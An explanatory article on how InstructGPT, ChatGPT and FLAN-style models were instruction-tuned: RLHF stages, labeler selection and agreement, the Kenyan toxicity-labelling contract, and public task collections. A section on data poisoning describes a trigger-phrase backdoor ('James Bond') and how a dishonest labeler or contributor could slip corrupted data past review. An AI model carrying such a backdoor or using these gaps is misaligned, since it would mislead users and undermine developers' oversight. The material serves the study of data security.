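# The crowd-sourced data behind instruction-tuned models such as InstructGPT, ChatGPT and FLAN

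## What is an instruction-tuned model, and what data is it trained on?

An instruction-tuned model is a language model that its developers have trained a second time, on requests paired with good answers, so that it carries out new requests. A language model is a program that takes text and computes how probable each possible next word is. ChatGPT is the best-known instruction-tuned model. Google's FLAN (2021) and OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) came before it. FLAN's developers made their training data by rewriting datasets that other researchers had published, while OpenAI paid people to write and judge answers.

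Instruction tuning is one part of post-training, the term for everything developers do to a model after its first, very large round of training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes post-training as highly labour-intensive, though less so as developers turn to synthetic data, meaning examples generated by software rather than people.

### Why predicting web text is not enough

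The first round is pretraining, in which developers train the model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text, most of it from the web. Whenever a prediction is off, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers. After weeks or months, this produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly.

A plausible continuation of a request is often not an answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of a base model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and continues with the same question about Germany and Italy, since such questions tend to come in lists. Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave another example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). Asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, GPT-3, the base model behind InstructGPT,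 might explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts what a random web page would contain. InstructGPT produced a sentence about people who went to the Moon and took pictures.

The main problem with a base model is that it answers unreliably, though these examples may suggest that it can't answer at all. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, shows GPT-3 responding to a question about a piece of code with four multiple-choice options, without choosing one. The researchers picked that prompt to illustrate a point, and they report that GPT-3 does answer it about half the time. A carefully worded prompt makes an answer more likely. Labelers (the people OpenAI paid to write and rate text) preferred InstructGPT's outputs to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3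 was given a few worked examples before the request.

That fits the account in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which says the further training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The argument is that this training was too small to teach the model much that was new. Supervised training and reinforcement learning on the largest InstructGPT model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Lambert holds a similar view but thinks people have pushed it too far. Post-training now takes a growing share of the computing budget (about 5% for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model). It also seems to change more than a model's style, since reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can get a base model to write out long chains of reasoning that raise its scores on many other tests.

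### One request through the stages

Suppose somebody types, "Write a two-sentence note asking my neighbour to keep her dog quiet after ten at night." This request can illustrate the stages that Ouyang and colleagues used to train InstructGPT. Lambert treats those stages as the standard recipe of that period.

**Pretraining.** Each record at this stage is a passage of text, such as a forum thread in which tenants complain about barking. The data doesn't include our request, and no record has the form of a request and a reply. A base model given our request might continue it with another complaint, or with the next exercise from a letter-writing textbook.

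**Supervised training on demonstrations.** Now the record has two parts. The prompt is the request itself, and in InstructGPT's case it came either from a labeler or from a customer who had typed it into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. The other part is the demonstration, an answer that a labeler writes to show what the assistant should say:

> Hi Ana, would you mind keeping Biscuit indoors after ten? The barking carries into our bedroom, and we would be very grateful.

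The labeler has never met the customer and has to guess what he wanted. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the guess may be wrong.

Before training, software wraps the record in a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers that show where each turn begins and ends and whose turn it is. The usual roles are the system (standing instructions from the developer), the user and the assistant. The calculation is then the same as in pretraining, except that developers often count only the errors on the answer, so that the model learns to write the note and not the request. If *x* is the prompt and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the tokens of the demonstration, training reduces

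> loss = − Σ log p(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁ … *yₜ*₋₁)

which falls as the model assigns a higher probability to each token the labeler actually wrote. Repeat this over thousands of varied records and the model begins to answer requests that no labeler ever saw.

**Training a reward model on comparisons.** A demonstration gives one good answer but doesn't show how bad other answers are. So the developer has the model write several notes and asks a labeler to rank them. Suppose note A is polite and two sentences long, note B is polite but five sentences long, and note C threatens to call the police. The labeler ranks A above B and B above C. Each pair from that ranking is a comparison, a judgement that one answer to a prompt is better than another. Each record consists of the prompt, the better note and the worse note. OpenAI's labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which gives 6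 to 36 pairs per prompt. They also scored each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice.

The developer uses the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. For each comparison, training reduces

> loss = − log σ( *r*(*x*, better answer) − *r*(*x*, worse answer) )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result of σ can be read as a predicted probability that a labeler would prefer the first answer. If the two notes get equal scores, the prediction is 50%; if A scores two points more than C, it is about 88%. Only the gap matters, so the scores have no absolute meaning.

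Reward models are useful stand-ins for a person's judgment, but quite far from perfect. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four of them at a time. These models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of labelers in the left-out group 69.6% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

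**Reinforcement learning.** The record shrinks to the prompt. The model writes a note, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the model so that high-scoring notes become more likely. What the algorithm tries to raise is roughly

> *r*(*x*, *y*) − β log( π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*) )

Here π is the model being trained, π₀ is the model after training on the demonstrations, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from π₀. Without that penalty, the model can learn to produce text that gets a high score but that no person would like. This procedure, which trains an assistant to get high scores from a reward model built on people's comparisons, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the procedure.

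For InstructGPT, the work was divided as follows.

| Stage | Record | Prompt from | Answer from | Judgement from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A passage of text | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody |
| Supervised training | Request and demonstration | Customer or labeler | Labeler | Nobody; the demonstration counts as correct |
| Reward model | Request, better answer, worse answer | Customer or labeler | Model | Labeler |
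| Reinforcement learning | Request | Customer | Model, during training | Reward model |

No person reads the notes that the model writes in the last stage as it writes them. The labelers' opinions and habits shape the assistant through the reward model, sometimes in ways nobody intended. When OpenAI (2022) announced ChatGPT, it admitted that the model was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT tended to hedge because they had told labelers to reward humility about uncertain claims and the reward model had learned that preference.

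Training has expanded since 2022. Lambert puts the usual number of supervised examples at around a million, most of them synthetic, compared with roughly ten thousand, mostly written by people, in the InstructGPT era. Developers have also added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer to, say, a mathematics problem. A program could count the sentences in our note to the neighbour, but would find it harder to judge whether the note was tactful.

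### FLAN and InstructGPT

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) defined instruction tuning as further training on a collection of datasets described through instructions. Because writing a large set of instructions and answers from scratch would have taken too many resources, they converted 62 existing research datasets. They used templates, which are fixed wordings that turn a dataset record into an instruction and an answer. For example, a film review dataset might pair a review with the label "positive". The template puts a question before the review, asking whether its sentiment is positive or negative, and the label becomes the answer. They then tested their model, FLAN, on kinds of task that they had kept out of training. It beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model had worked examples in the prompt. The instructions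 seem to have mattered, since a model trained on the same data without them did substantially worse. In models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, however, instruction tuning hurt performance on unseen tasks. FLAN stopped at the supervised stage and used no comparisons or reward model.

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI gathered prompts that customers had submitted in its Playground, hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and rank outputs, and ran all the stages described above. The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. For ChatGPT, released in November 2022, OpenAI used the same methods but mixed the InstructGPT data with new dialogues. Trainers wrote both the user's and the assistant's side of these dialogues, with suggestions from a model.

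Ouyang and colleagues also compared the approaches directly, by training GPT-3 on FLAN's data. Labelers preferred InstructGPT's output to this model's 78% of the time, probably because research datasets lean towards tasks with answers that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The test conditions favoured InstructGPT, though, because the prompts came from its users and OpenAI had hired and instructed the labelers.

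### Why contributions from outside carry a risk

Both approaches depend on data from people the developer barely knows or doesn't know at all, and some of them might want to do damage. Data poisoning means adding training data intended to make the finished model misbehave. Often the attacker wants the model to misbehave only when a prompt contains certain words, called a trigger phrase.

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) uses "James Bond" as a harmless example of a trigger phrase. Someone could slip a number of bad examples that mention James Bond into a training set, and the finished model would still summarise, translate and write headlines as well as ever on ordinary prompts, so a developer who tested it on those would probably notice nothing. But if a user asked for a title for an article about the new James Bond film, the model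 would output only the letter "e".

Developers leave this opening because training on varied tasks improves their models so much. In the experiments of Wei and colleagues, performance on unseen tasks generally rose as they added more kinds of task to the training set, and it had not levelled off when they ran out of kinds to add. As a result, Wan and colleagues note, a later version of FLAN drew on more than a thousand public datasets, and an academic collection called Super-NaturalInstructions encouraged anyone to submit tasks. They worry that a model that applies lessons from a few tasks to many others may do the same with a bad lesson.

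Close reading does not scale in the same way. At one minute per example, a single reviewer would need more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, to read a million examples. Even OpenAI, which had screened and trained a small team of contractors, had most InstructGPT comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. Ouyang and colleagues give cost as the reason.

How much an outsider could influence the model depends on which part of a training record they control. Wan and colleagues mention OpenAI's use of customer prompts together with the open task collections, but a Playground customer supplied only the request, and a labeler wrote the demonstration or judged the answers. Someone who contributes a dataset to a public collection supplies both the prompt and the answer, so they have a far more direct way to teach the model something false.

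## Who wrote and checked the data behind InstructGPT and ChatGPT?

OpenAI described the data behind InstructGPT in detail and the data behind ChatGPT in two short paragraphs. It checked InstructGPT's data for quality and personal information. Ouyang and colleagues don't describe any check for people who submit bad data on purpose.

### How much came from labelers and how much from customers

InstructGPT had three sets of training prompts, one for each stage after pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues report how many prompts in each set came from labelers and how many from customers. They also report the average number of prompts per customer, which lets readers estimate how many customers contributed.

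| Training set | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Average per customer | Customers, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | 1.65 | 870 |
| Comparisons | 6,623 | 26,584 | 5.35 | 5,000 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 6.01 | 5,200 |

Adding the customer counts together could overstate the total, because the same person may appear in all three sets. The researchers also held back some prompts for validation, or checking a model while it trains.

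Labelers wrote 89% of the prompts in the demonstration set but only 20% of those in the comparison set, and customers supplied the rest. Customers therefore had a lot of influence over which requests were used to train InstructGPT, but none over what counted as a good answer.

Labelers wrote fewer than 11,295 separate instructions, because many of these prompts came from a labeler writing one instruction with several worked examples, which the researchers then turned into several training records. For example, if a labeler wrote an instruction to give the sentiment of a tweet and added five tweets with the right answers, that would yield five records. Each record would show the model four of the tweets with their answers and have it label the remaining one.

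This probably explains why so many of the demonstrations are short. Half the answers to labelers' prompts are 18 tokens or fewer, although the prompts average 437. Answers to customers' prompts average 88 tokens. Including the validation data, InstructGPT's demonstrations total about 620,000 tokens, roughly the length of four or five novels.

These numbers describe the models in the research paper. Customers used updated versions, which OpenAI says it trained on the same human feedback but by a slightly different method.

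### How OpenAI collected the prompts

OpenAI couldn't start with customers' prompts, because people seldom gave GPT-3 instructions. They tended to write text for it to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names with the third one left blank. So the researchers asked labelers to make up instructions. Some could be about anything, as long as the tasks varied, and others came with worked examples like the tweets above. Labelers based the rest on the uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's API, the service through which developers send requests to its models. To protect the applicants, a separate labeler first reduced their applications to vague descriptions of tasks.

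OpenAI trained the first InstructGPT model on this material, using only supervised training, and released it in beta in January 2021. Customers typed instructions into the model because it responded to them, and OpenAI collected these instructions as prompts for the next models.

OpenAI took the prompts only from the Playground. Whenever a user switched to an InstructGPT model there, OpenAI displayed a notice that it might train future models on the prompts. It also told developers this in their Slack channel. It left out requests that customers' finished apps sent to the model, because informed consent was easier to get in the Playground.

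The people who wrote the instructions were not representative of the public. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted people to the API from a waitlist that started with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this biased the group towards OpenAI's own networks. An automatic classifier labelled about 96% of the instructions as English, and the researchers think the true share may be 99% or more.

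OpenAI then removed near-duplicates by looking for prompts that shared a long opening. If a customer repeatedly pasted in the same page of instructions and changed only the product name at the end, this check would catch most of the copies. OpenAI also limited how many prompts could come from one source. The limit is 200 per user ID in the paper's main text, but roughly 200 per organisation in the appendix. Since an organisation may have many users, the difference could affect how much of the data a single attacker could have supplied.

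OpenAI's accounts also differ on how it handled personal information. Ouyang and colleagues write that they filtered out training prompts that contained it, which means discarding those prompts. According to OpenAI's January 2022 post, human annotators edited personal details out of all prompts before adding them to the training set. If people did edit them all, somebody at least glanced at each of the 31,144 reinforcement learning prompts. Otherwise, nobody may have read many of them, because that stage doesn't need labelers.

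### How OpenAI chose the labelers

OpenAI found its labelers through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. OpenAI wanted people who would notice when an answer might harm or offend someone, because customers' prompts could be about almost anything. Labelers marked 6.9% of the prompts in the comparison training set as sensitive, and 0.9% of those in the demonstration set.

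Candidates took a screening test with four parts:

- They flagged prompts and answers that might stir up strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political text. The researchers had already labelled the same material and measured how often the candidate agreed with them.
- They ranked several answers to a customer's prompt by overall quality, and the researchers again compared the result with their own.
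- They wrote answers to a few sensitive prompts that called for some tact. The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. For legal reasons OpenAI couldn't hire people by demographic group, so it asked this question to get a team that covered many areas between them.

The researchers used soft cut-offs of about 75% agreement with their own flags and rankings and an average score of 6 out of 7 on the written answers. They made the final choice subjectively, using anonymised records.

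Magee, Arora and Munn (2022), in *Structured Like a Language Model*, point out that OpenAI measured the labelers' competence against its own researchers' labels. The test favoured people who judged text as those researchers did, which is sensible if the researchers judged well. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned InstructGPT partly to their own preferences, since they wrote the labelers' instructions and settled the hard cases.

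After hiring the labelers, OpenAI trained them for the project, gave them detailed written instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues say they kept the team small because close communication is easier with a few people who do the work full-time. Their paper thanks nearly 40 labelers by name.

What we know about the labelers as a group comes from a voluntary, anonymous survey that 19 of them answered. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and there were nearly equal numbers of men and women. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each and Americans 17%. Nearly nine in ten had a university degree, and about the same share said OpenAI paid them fairly. Just under a third found the work repetitive. These percentages are rough, since 22% here means four people and more than half the team may not have replied.

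### What labelers counted as a good answer

OpenAI asked its labelers to look for three qualities in an answer: helpfulness (doing what the user wanted), truthfulness and harmlessness. These can conflict, most obviously when a user asks for something dangerous. OpenAI had labelers put helpfulness first when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

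OpenAI put helpfulness first when training InstructGPT, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when evaluating it. Ouyang and colleagues explain that they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that putting these first in training would have required hard decisions about when the model should refuse, which they left for later work. They also worried that a model trained to refuse might turn down innocent requests. As one might expect, InstructGPT mostly does what the user asks even where this could cause real harm, which they list as perhaps the models' greatest limitation. When they told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

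Labelers had to use judgment when comparing answers. In its evaluation instructions, OpenAI told them to normally rank a truthful and harmless answer above a more helpful one. But they were to prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not on a high-stakes subject such as medical or legal advice. For borderline cases, OpenAI told labelers to ask which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

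Labelers could skip a prompt if the task was very unclear. They were also generally supposed to skip prompts they lacked the expertise to evaluate, though some used a translation service for simple instructions in languages they didn't speak. Early in the project, OpenAI asked them whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because labelers had to speculate too much about how people would use the text. OpenAI replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

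### From one ranking to 36 comparisons

A labeler who ranks answers produces comparisons much faster than one who looks at two answers at a time. With *K* answers to a prompt, each can be paired with *K* − 1 others, and halving the total avoids counting every pair twice:

> number of pairs = *K*(*K* − 1) / 2

Four answers to a prompt give 6 pairs and nine give 36, so the 33,207 training prompts in the comparison set must have produced roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties.

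These pairs are not independent pieces of evidence. All 36 come from one person looking at one set of answers, perhaps in a few minutes, and if she misread the prompt then many of the 36 may be wrong together. Ouyang and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. When they shuffled all the pairs into one big dataset, each answer turned up in as many as eight different pairs, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass, which means that it learned quirks of the training examples and did worse on new ones. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging over them:

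> loss = − (1 / number of pairs) × Σ log σ( *r*(*x*, better answer) − *r*(*x*, worse answer) )

This is the same loss as before, except that it is averaged over the prompt's pairs of answers. It falls as the reward model gives a higher probability to the labeler's choice. The averaging keeps a prompt with nine answers from outweighing a prompt with four.

The loss is much larger when the labeler prefers an answer that the reward model rated as unlikely to win. Suppose the model scores answer A two points above answer B, which gives A an 88% chance of being preferred. If the labeler prefers A, the loss for that pair is about 0.13. If she prefers B, it is about 2.13, and training changes the scores much more. This corrects the reward model's mistakes, but the calculation is the same if the labeler was careless or dishonest, because it doesn't account for whether she was right.

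### How often labelers agreed

The screened and trained labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, give or take 1.5 points. Ouyang and colleagues call this quite high for such a complicated task, and compare it with an earlier OpenAI project on summarising text, in which the researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

OpenAI also hired a separate group of held-out labelers, who produced no training data. They came from the same two companies as the training labelers but didn't take the screening test. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more often than the training labelers did. OpenAI had used the test to select people who agreed with its researchers and were alert to sensitive content, so there was no particular reason to expect those people to agree more with one another. The gap might also come from differences in what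 each group rated. The held-out labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training labelers did.

The reward models' accuracy fits with this. It was 72.4% for labelers whose choices they had been trained on and less than three points lower for other labelers. The models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would, and the small drop suggests that they had mostly learned tastes the whole team shared. This is reassuring about the influence of any one labeler's peculiar opinions, but less so about peculiar opinions shared by the whole team, since everyone in the test had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions.

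For most comparisons, OpenAI collected a judgment from only one contractor, so it seldom had a second judgment to help identify unreliable ones. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that several labels per example would show where people disagree, and that the average preference isn't always the right one to follow. For instance, if a text mainly affects a minority group, it may make sense to give more weight to labelers from that group.

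### Did any of these checks look for sabotage?

The table below sorts OpenAI's checks by what they were for.

| Check | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Screening test for labelers | Quality |
| Training, written instructions and a shared chat room | Quality |
| Skipping prompts that are unclear or need missing expertise | Quality |
| Agreement figures and held-out labelers | Quality, and whether other people share the labelers' preferences |
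| Consent message, with no production traffic | Privacy |
| Removal of personal information | Privacy |
| Removal of near-duplicates and the limit of 200 prompts | Variety |
| No customer in both the training and the test data | Fair testing |

The right-hand column doesn't include sabotage. Ouyang and colleagues don't describe mixing questions with known answers into labelers' ordinary work, or checking for labelers whose rankings drifted in a strange direction. OpenAI may have run such checks without reporting them, or may have seen little need for them because the team was small and closely supervised. The paper mentions no sign that anybody tried to corrupt the data.

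Some of the checks would have made sabotage harder anyway. A person who wanted to damage the data would first have had to pass the screening test, then avoid raising suspicion among the researchers who answered questions in the chat room. The limit of 200 prompts per customer was meant to keep the data varied, but it also stopped any one customer from filling the dataset with their own prompts.

Individual rankings were the weak point, because for most prompts only one labeler ranked the answers. If 40 labelers shared the work evenly, each ranked the answers to about 830 training prompts, or 2.5% of the comparison set. Even conscientious labelers disagreed more than a quarter of the time, so a few dishonest rankings would have been very hard to tell from honest disagreement. A labeler who cheated constantly would have stood out more, but only if somebody had compared her rankings with other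 people's. OpenAI could have done this, since it must have given some of the same items to several people to calculate agreement figures. Ouyang and colleagues report only the averages and don't say whether they used the figures to investigate or remove anyone.

### What OpenAI said about ChatGPT's data

When OpenAI announced ChatGPT in November 2022, it called the people who produced the new data "AI trainers" rather than labelers. It converted the InstructGPT data into dialogue form and mixed it with the trainers' new dialogues, so some of the text behind ChatGPT's first version came from the 40 contractors and the Playground customers.

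For the comparisons, trainers chatted with the model. OpenAI picked one of the model's messages at random, had the model write several alternatives, and asked trainers to rank them. It then used the resulting reward models to train the assistant, and repeated the process several times.

In InstructGPT's comparison set, four out of five prompts came from customers. In the new ChatGPT data that OpenAI describes, trainers wrote the user's side as well, which gave them more control over each record and left outsiders no obvious way to contribute except through the older material. Demonstrations were also no longer purely human work, because trainers could borrow from a model's suggestions, though OpenAI didn't say how often they did.

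OpenAI acknowledged that demonstrations in general pose a problem because the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned, not on what the trainer knows. Suppose a trainer knows the year a village church was built and includes it in her answer. If the model didn't learn that date in pretraining, her answer, though accurate, may train it to make things up, such as by confidently stating a year whenever someone asks about a church.

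In its short announcement of ChatGPT, OpenAI left out nearly everything that Ouyang and colleagues had reported for InstructGPT. It didn't give the number of conversations or rankings, or the proportions in which it mixed old and new data. Nor did it say how many trainers there were, where it found them, what instructions they followed, how often they agreed or whether anyone reviewed their work. OpenAI may have kept the screening test and the privacy filters, but the announcement doesn't confirm this.

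According to Geo News' *$15/hour contractors fuelling ChatGPT's power*, OpenAI's contractors earned wages starting at $15 an hour, without benefits, for work that included teaching its systems to give better responses in ChatGPT. The article centres on a contractor named Savreux. Ouyang and colleagues thank an Alexej Savreux among InstructGPT's labelers. If he is the same man, at least one person worked on both systems.

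### What the workers in Kenya labelled

The best-known account of the labour behind ChatGPT is *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, published in TIME in January 2023. Perrigo (2023) reported that OpenAI had hired Sama, a San Francisco company with staff in Kenya, to label passages of violent, hateful and sexually abusive text for training a toxicity filter. As far as Perrigo reports, the Sama workers didn't write or rank ChatGPT's answers.

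The filter is a separate model that classifies text as toxic or not. OpenAI needed many labelled examples of toxic text to train it, and from November 2021 it sent Sama tens of thousands of passages. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's workers had contributed to a detection tool that OpenAI later built into ChatGPT, where it could block toxic answers before users saw them. The spokesperson said the work had also helped remove toxic material from training datasets, so the labels could affect what a model learned, but only by excluding text.

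OpenAI said in its announcement that ChatGPT used the company's Moderation API to warn about or block some kinds of unsafe content. Magee and colleagues describe OpenAI's moderation model as a separate model, built from a small version of GPT-3, that scores text for sexual, hateful and violent content, self-harm and harassment. It is reasonable to guess that Sama's labels went into this system, but neither Perrigo nor OpenAI's announcement makes that link.

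Perrigo based his article on interviews with four of the workers and on hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips. The documents show three contracts worth about $200,000 in total and around three dozen workers split into teams for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. But Sama said that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, and that the $12.50 also had to cover its premises and other costs. Three workers said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70. All four said the work had left them mentally scarred and that counselling was rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that therapists were available at any time.

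Sama employed quality analysts, more senior labelers who checked the others' work, a layer of review that Ouyang and colleagues don't mention for InstructGPT. It also paid commission for accuracy as well as speed. Someone who deliberately mislabeled passages might have made the filter miss some toxic text or block harmless text, but would have had to get past the analysts. The problems seem to have come from hard cases rather than dishonest labeling. One worker asked OpenAI's researchers how to label a sexual story in which a character's consent was ambiguous, and the document Perrigo saw contains no reply.

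Sama cancelled the contracts in February 2022, eight months early, and delivered its last labels in March. It said it did so because OpenAI had asked it to collect images, including some in illegal categories, for a separate project that seems to have been unrelated to ChatGPT. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted child sexual abuse material. Sama employees told Perrigo that managers had given them another reason, the bad publicity from an earlier TIME article about the company's work for Facebook. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid jobs at Sama, and others lost their jobs.

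Richard Mathenge, who worked on the ChatGPT project, later went public. Perrigo reports that in May 2023 he was among 150 African AI workers who voted to set up a union for content moderators, and that in July he and three former colleagues petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate how large technology companies outsource work to the country.

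## How were FLAN and the other public task collections put together?

Unlike InstructGPT's training data, FLAN's is a task collection, meaning many existing datasets rewritten as instructions and merged into one training set. Other people had already done most of the human work, often years earlier and for a different purpose. The researchers who assembled these collections took great care over the instructions but, as far as they describe, mostly accepted the underlying records as they were.

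### From a dataset record to an instruction

Wei and colleagues converted 62 datasets from TensorFlow Datasets, a public library, into instructions. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension, and wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so that a dataset of labelled film reviews might also produce instructions to write a review.

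One of the datasets was SNLI, a set of about 570,000 pairs of English sentences. Each record has a premise, a hypothesis and a label. The label tells whether the hypothesis must be true if the premise is (entailment), must be false (contradiction) or could be either (neutral). Take an invented record with the premise "A woman is selling oranges from a cart", the hypothesis "Somebody is selling fruit" and the label "entailment". Templates could turn it into any of these training examples:

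| Template | Instruction | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | If a woman is selling oranges from a cart, is it also true that somebody is selling fruit? Choose yes, maybe or no. | Yes |
| Reworded | "A woman is selling oranges from a cart." Can we conclude from this that somebody is selling fruit? Choose yes, maybe or no. | Yes |
| Reversed | Write a sentence that must be true if a woman is selling oranges from a cart. | Somebody is selling fruit. |

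FLAN's classification instructions end with a list of permitted answers, because otherwise the model might spread its probability over different wordings of the same answer, such as "yes", "correct" and "it does".

All three rows depend on the label, and rewording them wouldn't fix a wrong one. If somebody had mistakenly marked this pair as a contradiction, the first two examples would teach the model to answer "no", and the third would present "Somebody is selling fruit" as a sentence that can't be true.

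Wei and colleagues used at most 30,000 examples from any dataset, so about 95% of SNLI never went into FLAN. They also limited how often the large datasets came up during training. The chance that the next example came from dataset *i* was roughly

> min(*nᵢ*, 3,000) / Σ min(*nⱼ*, 3,000)

where *nᵢ* is the number of examples from that dataset and the sum runs over every dataset in the mixture. A dataset with 30,000 examples came up no more often than one with 3,000, and only ten times as often as one with 300. The researchers set these limits for balance. Like OpenAI's limit of 200 prompts per customer, though, they also restricted how much harm a single corrupted source could do.

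The whole training run covered about 246 million tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the text used in pretraining, and took about 60 hours.

### How well FLAN handled new kinds of task

A model trained on one inference dataset may do well on another, such as SNLI, without having learned to follow instructions in general. Wei and colleagues therefore held out whole clusters of datasets. Before testing on inference, they removed every inference dataset from training, along with the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is a similar skill. They trained a separate model for each cluster they tested, so the published results for "FLAN" come from several models.

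FLAN's win over GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets depends on choosing the template with the best validation score for each dataset. GPT-3's published scores may also have benefited from well-chosen prompts. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, tried ten wordings of an inference test called RTE on a GPT-3 model that OpenAI offered through its API. The wording from the GPT-3 paper scored 58.8%, below the published 63.5%. The other nine had a median of 53%, about the same as guessing. OpenAI hadn't confirmed that this was the same model as in its paper, so the comparison is imperfect.

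FLAN gained little on tasks that already looked like text to continue. On seven tests of common sense or identifying what a pronoun refers to, it beat its base model on only three. Wei and colleagues think instructions are largely redundant when the task is to finish a sentence.

Instruction tuning hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks may use up a small model's entire capacity, while a large model has room left to learn how to follow instructions.

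Webson and colleagues found that their training helped even a 3-billion-parameter version of T0, a model released about a month after FLAN, so the harm Wei and colleagues observed doesn't seem to be a general rule about small models. Webson and colleagues point to two differences that might explain the results. They started from T5, a Google model that had learned to fill in missing stretches of text before it learned to predict what comes next, and their templates were more varied than FLAN's. They didn't test which difference mattered.

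### T0 and its volunteer template writers

T0 came out of BigScience, a year-long open research project started by Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. More than 950 researchers took part in the wider project. BigScience put out an open call to the research community for templates, and 36 people from 24 institutions answered it in time for the T0 paper. By January 2022, almost 50 contributors had written about 2,000 templates for some 170 English datasets. They named the collection the Public Pool of Prompts, or P3.

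Contributors wrote templates in a tool that Nayak, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *PromptSource*, describe in five steps:

1. The contributor picks a dataset and browses its records.
2. She writes a template with placeholders for the record's fields, and the tool displays the result on real examples.
3. She notes the valid answers, how to score them and whether the template keeps the dataset's original task.
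4. She writes variants. The guidelines encouraged 5 to 10 or more per dataset.
5. Software runs automatic tests, and other contributors review the templates before adding them to the collection.

Reviewers checked whether a template was in natural language and whether an adult without special training could understand the task. The answer part was supposed to contain only the answer. Contributors otherwise had a lot of freedom. In one template for a dataset of duplicate questions, an administrator of the website Quora asks the model whether he can merge two posts.

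These rules covered the template and the notes attached to it. A contributor who scrolled through examples might well have spotted a mislabelled record, but Nayak and colleagues don't describe a procedure for correcting one. They also point out that agreement between people, a common measure of quality, doesn't work for templates because the project wanted contributors to write different ones.

The variety of the volunteers' templates seems to have helped. When Webson and colleagues went from one template per dataset to an average of 5.7, the median score rose on 8 of 11 unseen datasets. Adding templates that changed the original task, such as writing a question to fit an answer, raised the median on 9 of the 11. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 datasets with about one-sixteenth of the parameters.

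### Super-NaturalInstructions and its reviewers

P3's volunteers wrote templates for datasets that other people had published. The next large collection, *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022), let outsiders submit whole tasks, including the records. It contains 1,616 tasks in 55 languages, with about 5 million records, from 88 contributors. Some had answered a public invitation, and others were students contributing as part of a course at Arizona State University.

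Contributors could adapt a public dataset, use by-products of crowdsourcing such as workers' ratings of one another's questions, or invent a simple artificial task such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Each task came with a definition and usually a few right and wrong answers with explanations. The definitions averaged 57 words, compared with 8 for FLAN. The researchers limited each task to 6,500 records.

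To submit a task, a contributor opened a pull request on GitHub, which is a proposal to add a file to a shared project. Wang and colleagues describe three rounds of checks:

- Software checked that the file had the expected fields, contained no duplicate records and didn't lean too heavily towards one label.
- One or two other contributors checked that the instructions were clear, grammatical and sufficient for an average speaker to do the task. A typical submission went through four to six rounds over several days.
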